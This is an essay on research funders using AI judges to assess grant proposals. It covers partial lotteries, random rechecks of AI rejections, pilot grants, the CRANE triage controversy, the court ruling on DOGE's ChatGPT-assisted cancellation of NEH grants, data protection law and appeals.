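1. The funder gives each proposal a range of plausible quality, such as the range from its lowest review score to its highest.
2. It treats one proposal as better than another only if its whole range is higher.
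3. It considers every ranking that fits these comparisons, and finds the odds that would fund as many of the truly best proposals as possible if the least favourable ranking were correct.
4. It adjusts the odds so that a proposal can never lose while a clearly worse one wins, then holds the draw.

The table shows how this works for four proposals.

| Proposal | Range of scores | Chance with money for one | Chance with money for two |
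|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4–6 | 50% | 100% |
| B | 2–5 | 50% | 33% |
| C | 2–3 | 0% | 33% |
| D | 1–3 | 0% | 33% |

Only B could be better than A, so A must be one of the best two proposals. Any of the others could be the other one. If the funder picked A and B, it might fund only one of the best two. With the lottery, it will fund an average of 1.33 of them, whichever ranking is correct.

The example also shows two weaknesses. First, B has the same chance as C when there is money for two, although B's range extends much higher. MERIT uses only the order of the ranges, so it gives an unlikely ranking as much weight as a likely one. Second, B's chance falls from 50% to 33% when the funder has more money. This can happen in real competitions. When Goldberg and colleagues applied the Swiss National Science Foundation's method to its 2020 data, funding 90 grants instead of 89 reduced some proposals'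 chances from 75% to 52%.

In simulations where reviewers' errors followed a known pattern, MERIT found about as many of the best proposals as the Swiss method or a ranking that corrected for strict reviewers. It did better when the least favourable ranking was correct, as expected from its design. These tests do not show whether MERIT would fund more successful projects.

The share of proposals left to chance depends heavily on how the funder chooses the ranges. MERIT left 3.4% to chance with the Swiss foundation's usual ranges, and 26.9% with ranges that allowed for any possible score wherever a reviewer had not scored a proposal.

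A funder using an AI judge could easily choose score ranges that are too narrow. The spread of a model's scores over ten runs doesn't reflect errors the model makes every time, so two proposals' ranges could look separate even when the funder has little reason to prefer either one. It would help to include scores from other models and from people, and to check how far the model's past scores were from reviewers' averages.

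Lotteries with sharp boundaries can also make an applicant's chance of selection depend heavily on a single review. In a later paper, *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, the same researchers (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) used data from the Swiss foundation and two machine-learning conferences to show that, under existing designs including MERIT, changing one review by one point could change that chance by more than 30 percentage points. In their alternative, the Clipped Linear Lottery, an applicant's chance rises in a straight line with her score, from 0% at a lower limit to 100% at an upper one. They prove that no rule that limits the effect of a single review this strictly could lose much less quality, as measured by the review scores, in the worst case.

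A smoother lottery would also change the rewards for gaming an AI judge. Suppose an applicant's chance rises steadily from 0% at a score of 4.4 to 100% at 5.0. A rewrite that adds 0.05 points then raises the chance of anyone in between by about 8 percentage points. With a fixed cut-off, the same rewrite would decide the outcome for the few applicants just below the line and do nothing for the rest. But applicants rarely know where the line will fall, so they might have about as much reason to game the judge under either system.

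### Rechecking a random sample of rejections

A more cautious design uses the AI only to reject the weakest proposals, which are also the ones human reviewers agree on most easily. But no one may notice when it wrongly rejects a proposal. Even la Caixa's human checks do not show how the rejected proposals would have done in full review.

A funder could estimate how many of the AI's rejections would have been funded after full review by sending a random sample of them to reviewers. The reviewers should not know which proposals the AI rejected, and those proposals should still be able to win. Suppose an AI rejects 250 of 500 proposals and the funder rechecks 50 of them. If none of the 50 wins, the funder can be 95% confident that full review would have funded no more than 13 of the 250. If the funder rechecks 100 and none wins, the limit falls to 5. At three reviews per proposal, 50 rechecks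 would take 150 reviews, compared with 750 for all 250 rejections.

If the funder makes only 100 awards, 13 mistakes would be a lot, so finding no mistakes in one small sample should not reassure it much. The funder could combine the results of several rounds or have the AI reject fewer proposals.

Rechecking proposals with a full review can find mistakes, as it did once in la Caixa's 2022 trial. It would also give the funder better training data than labelling every rejected proposal as weak.

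Human rechecks are less useful against biases that the reviewers share with the AI, because those reviewers would confirm many of the AI's rejections. Some critics of lotteries argue that most of the bias in peer review enters when reviewers sort proposals before the draw, a view that the philosopher Jamie Shaw describes and disputes. If the critics are right, a lottery after AI triage would come too late to help applicants the AI had rejected.

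### Judges that make different mistakes

Funders could also use several AI judges that differ from one another, which would reduce the risk of a monoculture. How much this improves an average score depends on how closely the judges agree. If *m* judges each have a predictive validity of *v*, and their scores have a correlation of *c* with one another, the validity of their average is

*v* × √(*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*c*))

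Three judges with a validity of 0.2 each have a combined validity of 0.29 if their scores correlate at 0.2, but only 0.21 if they correlate at 0.8.

Models bought from different companies may not differ enough. The models that Sandström and Thelwall tested agreed more with one another than with experts. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain and Creel (2025) argue that in healthcare, biases in society can lead every equally accurate model to treat some qualified people as risky. A lottery based on disagreement between models would then give those people no chance, because the models would all reject them.

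Giving the judges different information might work better. One model could read an anonymous research plan, another could check the plan's claims against published work, and a human specialist could consider whether the team is able to carry it out. This would cost more than running one model, and each judge might be less accurate on its own. A funder could use past proposals to check whether the judges' mistakes differed before relying on them.

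### Small first grants

All these designs rely on judging proposals, and those judgments may predict results poorly however many judges take part. A funder could instead give many applicants a small grant, then award larger sums based on what they achieve.

Suppose 200 people apply to a funder with £10 million, and each full project costs £500,000. The funder could choose 20 projects from their proposals. Or it could give 56 applicants £50,000 each for a pilot, then give the best 16 the remaining £450,000. If proposal scores have a validity of 0.2 and pilot results a validity of 0.5, the formula for selection gains gives these averages:

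| Plan | Full projects | Average gain over random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Choose from proposals | 20 | 0.35 standard deviations |
| Choose from pilots | 16 | 0.84 standard deviations |

The pilots produce better projects but fewer of them. Even if the 40 pilots that end early are worth nothing, the second plan produces more value as long as the standard deviation of project value is more than about 63% of the average. If pilot results have a validity of only 0.3, the standard deviation would have to be more than about 157% of the average. So small first grants make sense when projects differ greatly in value and pilot results are a good guide to which ones are best.

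Some indirect evidence suggests that early work can reveal how good an idea is. In Si and colleagues' experiment, AI-written ideas lost their lead over human ones once researchers had carried out both, which took only about 100 hours per idea. A short pilot would reveal much less about a ten-year study of ageing, and relying on pilots might push researchers towards questions with fast answers.

Staged funding also requires a second round of judging, and researchers may struggle to hire people while they wait for the decision. Anyone who misses a first grant has no pilot results to support an application for a larger one, the kind of lasting disadvantage that worries Jain and colleagues. The funder could reduce this disadvantage by using a weighted lottery for the first grants, where each mistake costs less money.

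### Paying for results

A funder can avoid predicting results by paying after the work is done, as with a prize. Applicants would gain nothing by overpromising, and the funder would not pay for failures.

With a prize, though, researchers would have to take the financial risk. If five equally able teams each spend £100,000 competing for one prize, it has to be at least £500,000 for them to break even on average. A rich university can afford to lose, but a young scientist without savings or a backer may be unable to enter. The losing teams' work is not necessarily wasted, because a failed experiment can teach other researchers something, which most rejected proposals don't.

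Judging results can also be easier than judging plans. If a prize is for a battery that keeps 90% of its capacity after 5,000 charges, a laboratory can test the battery and the funder hardly needs an AI judge. Without such a clear target, an AI judge would have to assess a written account of the results. The models that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested also preferred confident wording in finished papers.

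## Who answers for an AI decision

Whatever limits a funder puts on its AI judge, someone still has to explain and correct the AI's mistakes. In Britain, CRANE agreed to redo its review after academics protested about its AI rejections. In the United States, officials who had used ChatGPT to help cancel grants tried to blame it in court and lost.

### CRANE's unread proposals

CRANE is a UK cybersecurity research network led by Oxford University's computer science department with £6 million from EPSRC, according to ITPro's *New research network launched to bolster UK's cybersecurity*. In June 2026 it offered grants of up to £50,000, from a total of about £580,000, for projects lasting up to nine months. CRANE (2026) told applicants that it might use AI in the "initial assessment of proposals", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that an award panel would make the final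 ranking decisions.

Many applicants probably took this to mean that a person would read every proposal. But CRANE could use AI to reject half the proposals, let the panel rank the rest, and still claim to have followed its own wording. The promise of accountable reviewers did nothing for the applicants rejected this way, because no reviewer read their proposals. One topic CRANE had invited applicants to study was how to avoid automation bias (people's tendency to trust machines too readily) and "maintain meaningful human control".

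Rejecting half of the pool is also a demanding task for an AI judge. Thelwall and colleagues suggest using AI scores to help find the weakest proposals, but call the individual scores inaccurate.

CRANE had expected to announce its decisions by 11 September. Times Higher Education reported the AI rejections on 25 September, and by 5 October CRANE had promised to review all the applications again, including those the AI had let through. This is fairer than reconsidering only the rejected half, which would have judged the two halves by different tests. But it used up whatever time the AI had saved, and the first projects had been due to start in October.

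In early December, CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page listed the call as closed, with no results or explanation of the triage. Neither that page nor the call document identifies the AI tool or its instructions, so outsiders can't tell whether the AI applied all seven of the call's criteria, which include research quality and value for money, or only checked something simpler, such as whether a project was about cybersecurity. CRANE said it would keep a record of its decision-making until March 2030, so it should be able to work out how many of the eventual winners its AI had rejected.

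Reading the rejected proposals first would have taken relatively little time. CRANE limited even the largest proposals to 4,000 words. At 240 words a minute, one person could read a proposal of that length in about 17 minutes and 100 of them in about 28 hours.

### The cancelled humanities grants

The American case involved grants that applicants had already won. In April 2025, officials cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. On 7 May 2026, a federal judge, Colleen McMahon, ruled that the cancellations were unlawful. Her ruling, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), describes how the officials chose which grants to cancel.

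Applications to the NEH normally go through expert panels, staff and an advisory council before the chair decides. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding work on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and NEH staff rated existing grants by how closely they related to DEI and similar themes. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body Trump created to cut spending, then took over. Both were in their twenties and had never managed grants or reviewed humanities projects.

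Fox searched the grant descriptions for terms such as "gay", "indigenous" and "melting pot". He also used ChatGPT to look for links to DEI in grants that NEH staff had marked "N/A". He gave it each project's short description from a spreadsheet, but not the application or the expert reviews, and asked whether the project related "at all to DEI". ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and explain its answer, in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

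ChatGPT was therefore checking whether projects related to DEI, a vaguely defined topic, and not whether the research was good. The officials had chosen this test, and by including the words "at all" they invited ChatGPT to say yes to projects with only the faintest connection to DEI. The table shows some of the projects it linked to DEI.

| Project | ChatGPT's reason, in brief |
|---|---|
| Building a museum pavilion for a whale skeleton | It would create an inclusive experience |
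| Digitising recordings of Boston Pops concerts | It would share cultural heritage |
| Publishing the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | It would help people understand Roman history and law |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | It would celebrate Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| Studying how the plastics industry changed building codes | The industry had influenced city officials |

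Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with ratings from NEH staff. DOGE cancelled 1,057 grants because they were marked as related to DEI. It cancelled others because the Biden administration had awarded them, and spared only about 40 of that administration's grants. A better prompt would probably have saved few projects, since a grant that passed the DEI test could still be cancelled as a Biden-era award.

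The recipients did not even get ChatGPT's one-line reasons. The standard letter said that the NEH was moving its money "in a new direction in furtherance of the President's agenda" and alleged, without details, that each grant had failed to comply with its terms.

DOGE wrote and sent the letters and typed the signature of the NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald. McDonald did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. He had asked DOGE to spare projects if the reasons in the spreadsheet showed no real link to DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. McMahon called his name on the letters "a fig leaf".

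### Blaming the model

The government's lawyers argued that if anyone had classified grants by their viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not name one case where he had disagreed with ChatGPT's reason and spared the grant. McMahon compared the government's argument to that of a lawyer who blames AI for invented citations in a court filing.

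McMahon found the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. They violated the right to free speech, because DOGE had cancelled grants for the views they seemed to express. They also violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and DOGE had no legal authority over the NEH's grants. None of these findings depends on ChatGPT having made mistakes, so a more accurate model would not have made the cancellations lawful. McMahon wrote that the issue was DOGE's attempt to eliminate disfavoured ideas, whether or not its classifications made sense. The ruling does not stop funders from using AI to judge proposals.

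It does not stop them from choosing topics either. CRANE's first criterion was whether a project fitted the call, but applicants knew this before they wrote their proposals. DOGE applied a new test to people who had already won grants, some of whom had taken leave to do the work. Its test also contradicted the law that created the NEH, in which Congress told the agency to support work reflecting the diversity of American culture.

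McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters but did not require it to pay the grants immediately. Recipients may need to sue in a different court to get the money. The case may also continue. In August 2025, the scholarly associations that brought it appealed an earlier order, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. The Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* still listed the authors' parallel lawsuit as ongoing in August 2026.

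McMahon's reasoning about responsibility would apply just as well to CRANE, which also chose to use the tool and acted on its answers, although an American constitutional ruling does not bind British funders.

### Rules for reviewers and rules for funders

Most funders' rules on AI govern what individual reviewers may do. In 2023 NIH barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. Later that year the National Science Foundation set a narrower rule, barring reviewers from uploading any part of a proposal to AI tools it had not approved. That rule is mainly about confidentiality, so using an approved tool would comply with it.

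In its March 2026 guidelines, the ERC treats confidentiality and delegation as separate problems. A reviewer may upload a proposal to a university's own AI system if contracts prevent the provider from storing the text, training on it or letting outsiders see it. Even then, the reviewer may not ask the AI for any judgement of the proposal. This rules out having it draft a review for the reviewer to edit or check a finished review for important omissions.

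The ERC's ban on reviewers using AI to check for missed points may go too far. If an AI noticed that a clinical trial had no control group, the reviewer could check this against the proposal. The ERC answers that deciding what matters is part of the reviewer's job.

Rules like these would not have prevented CRANE's rejections, because they restrict reviewers and CRANE's AI acted before any reviewer was involved. A funder that wants people to make its decisions also needs rules for its own staff and for any organisation that hands out its money.

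UKRI announced its plans for assessment on 10 September 2026, the day before CRANE was due to announce its results. UKRI listed eight measures:

1. Limit applications to popular calls, in partnership with research organisations.
2. Put money for government priorities into larger and longer grants.
3. Let programme directors choose how to assess each call.
4. Verify some higher-risk applications in person, for example through interviews.
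5. Make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals.
6. Test triage by UKRI staff, including desk rejection.
7. Try scoring methods that balance excellence with a call's strategic aims.
8. Explore AI-assisted assessment, starting with a trial on past applications.

The AI trial carries little risk for applicants, since UKRI has already decided on their proposals. Staff triage could still reject good proposals, but an applicant could at least ask the person responsible to explain. Interviews may also show whether applicants understand a plan that an AI helped them write.

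UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, promised to keep "expert human judgement at the heart of every decision". That promise is too vague to settle cases like CRANE's, where a panel was supposed to make the final choices. UKRI could instead say whether anyone spending its money may reject a proposal that no person has read.

### Does data protection law cover grant rejections?

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation that lets a computer alone make an important decision about someone must tell that person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is stricter and generally prohibits such decisions unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The United States has no general federal equivalent.

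Neither law mentions grants, so each covers a rejection only if three conditions are met. First, the decision must use personal data. Most proposals contain some, and CRANE asked for details of each researcher's track record.

Second, there must be no meaningful human involvement. A rejection before anyone has read the proposal seems to meet this condition. Approving a list without looking at the proposals might not count as meaningful involvement. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the German credit agency Schufa that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

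The third condition is the hardest to judge. The decision must have a legal effect on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a professor £10,000 for a side project may not meet this test. But CRANE let early-career researchers apply for their own salaries, so a rejection could leave someone without a job. A funder could also argue that its decision concerns the university, which receives the money, rather than the researcher.

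The law therefore probably covers only some AI rejections. Even where it applies in Britain, a funder may be able to let AI reject proposals if it tells applicants and gives them access to a human.

### Is a human check a real check?

Having a person approve every AI rejection might not be enough for a funder to avoid these problems. Fox was a human in the loop, and there is no sign that he ever overruled ChatGPT to save a grant.

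*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), a field experiment by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, tested how people respond to an AI's advice. At MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures, 72 experts and 156 less specialised screeners assessed 48 entries to a competition on health equity. Some screeners worked without AI, while others saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, with or without reasons.

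Screeners who saw the AI's advice were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. When the advice came with reasons, they followed it 12 percentage points more often on criteria that called for personal judgement, but not significantly more often on more objective criteria. The AI influenced experts and other screeners in much the same way.

Following an AI's advice is good if the advice is right. A later version of the study compared the screeners' choices with in-depth expert evaluations and found that both groups with AI help chose better than those without it. Showing screeners the AI's reasons did not improve their choices further, and may have led them to reject more of the promising entries. The reasons seem to have persuaded people without helping them tell good advice from bad.

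This was a quick screening exercise with a model that is now old. Specialists with more time might be harder to sway, but newer models may write more convincing reasons. A funder could reduce the influence of those reasons by having each checker record a judgement before seeing the AI's. This would take longer because the checker would have to read the proposal properly.

The la Caixa Foundation's evaluators often overruled the models, so their checks seem to have been more than a formality. When checkers reinstate few of the proposals an AI rejects, they may be careless, or the AI may be right. A funder could find out which by adding to the AI's rejections some proposals that earlier reviewers had rated highly, each with a plausible reason for rejecting it. If the checkers reinstated only 4 out of 20, the funder would know that they were mostly trusting the AI. Rechecking a random sample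 of rejections, as the previous section described, would catch mistakes that the checkers had missed.

People who check an AI's decisions also need the power to change them. McDonald spotted that some of ChatGPT's reasons made no sense and objected to cancelling those grants, but he told Fox in the same email that "it's your decision".

### Reasons and appeals

The case for giving applicants reasons is strongest when no person has read their proposal. Applicants who know the reasons for a decision can spot a mistake, such as a budget table the AI overlooked, and have it corrected on appeal. Public funders also owe taxpayers some evidence that they are spending money sensibly.

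Defenders of AI judges can reply that human panels often give applicants little feedback and little chance to appeal. The British Academy tells unsuccessful applicants little more than whether they reached its lottery. NIH and the ERC consider complaints about errors in the process, but not about differences of scientific opinion. CRANE promised neither feedback nor an appeal in its call document, so applicants rejected by its human panel might have learned no more than those rejected by its AI.

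But UKRI applicants who reach full review can respond to the reviewers, and those whom an AI rejects at the start lose that chance. Human panels give short explanations partly because good ones take time to write. An AI can write a page of feedback on every proposal for very little money, so a funder that uses one has less excuse for not explaining its decisions.

A model can easily explain its score, but the explanation does not necessarily describe what produced the score. If the model marked a proposal down for cautious wording, it might still write a paragraph about weak methods. Human reviewers may do this too, since NIH reviewers' comments and scores did not match well in Pier and colleagues' study.

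The most useful reasons are ones that someone can check. If an AI writes that a budget leaves out the cost of a technician, the applicant can point to the page where it appears, but they can't answer "lacks ambition" that way. Even ChatGPT's poor reasons in the NEH case were useful because, unlike a bare yes or no, they let McDonald, and later the court, see how little sense some of the classifications made.

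Detailed reasons also have a drawback, since applicants can learn from them how to please the judge next time. A funder could limit this by reporting factual problems but not the scores.

Appeals don't have to cancel out the time AI saves. In the previous section's example, the AI's 250 rejections spare the funder 750 reviews. If 50 of those applicants appeal and each gets the full three reviews, the funder still avoids 600. But if appealing is free and easy, nearly every rejected applicant has a reason to try. To limit this, a funder could ask for a short statement of what the AI got wrong, and give a full review only if a staff member agrees that the mistake could have changed the result.

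Appeals will also help confident and well-advised applicants more than others. A first-time applicant may assume that the AI was right, or worry about annoying a funder she will need again. Random rechecks would give her proposal the same chance of a second look as a professor's.
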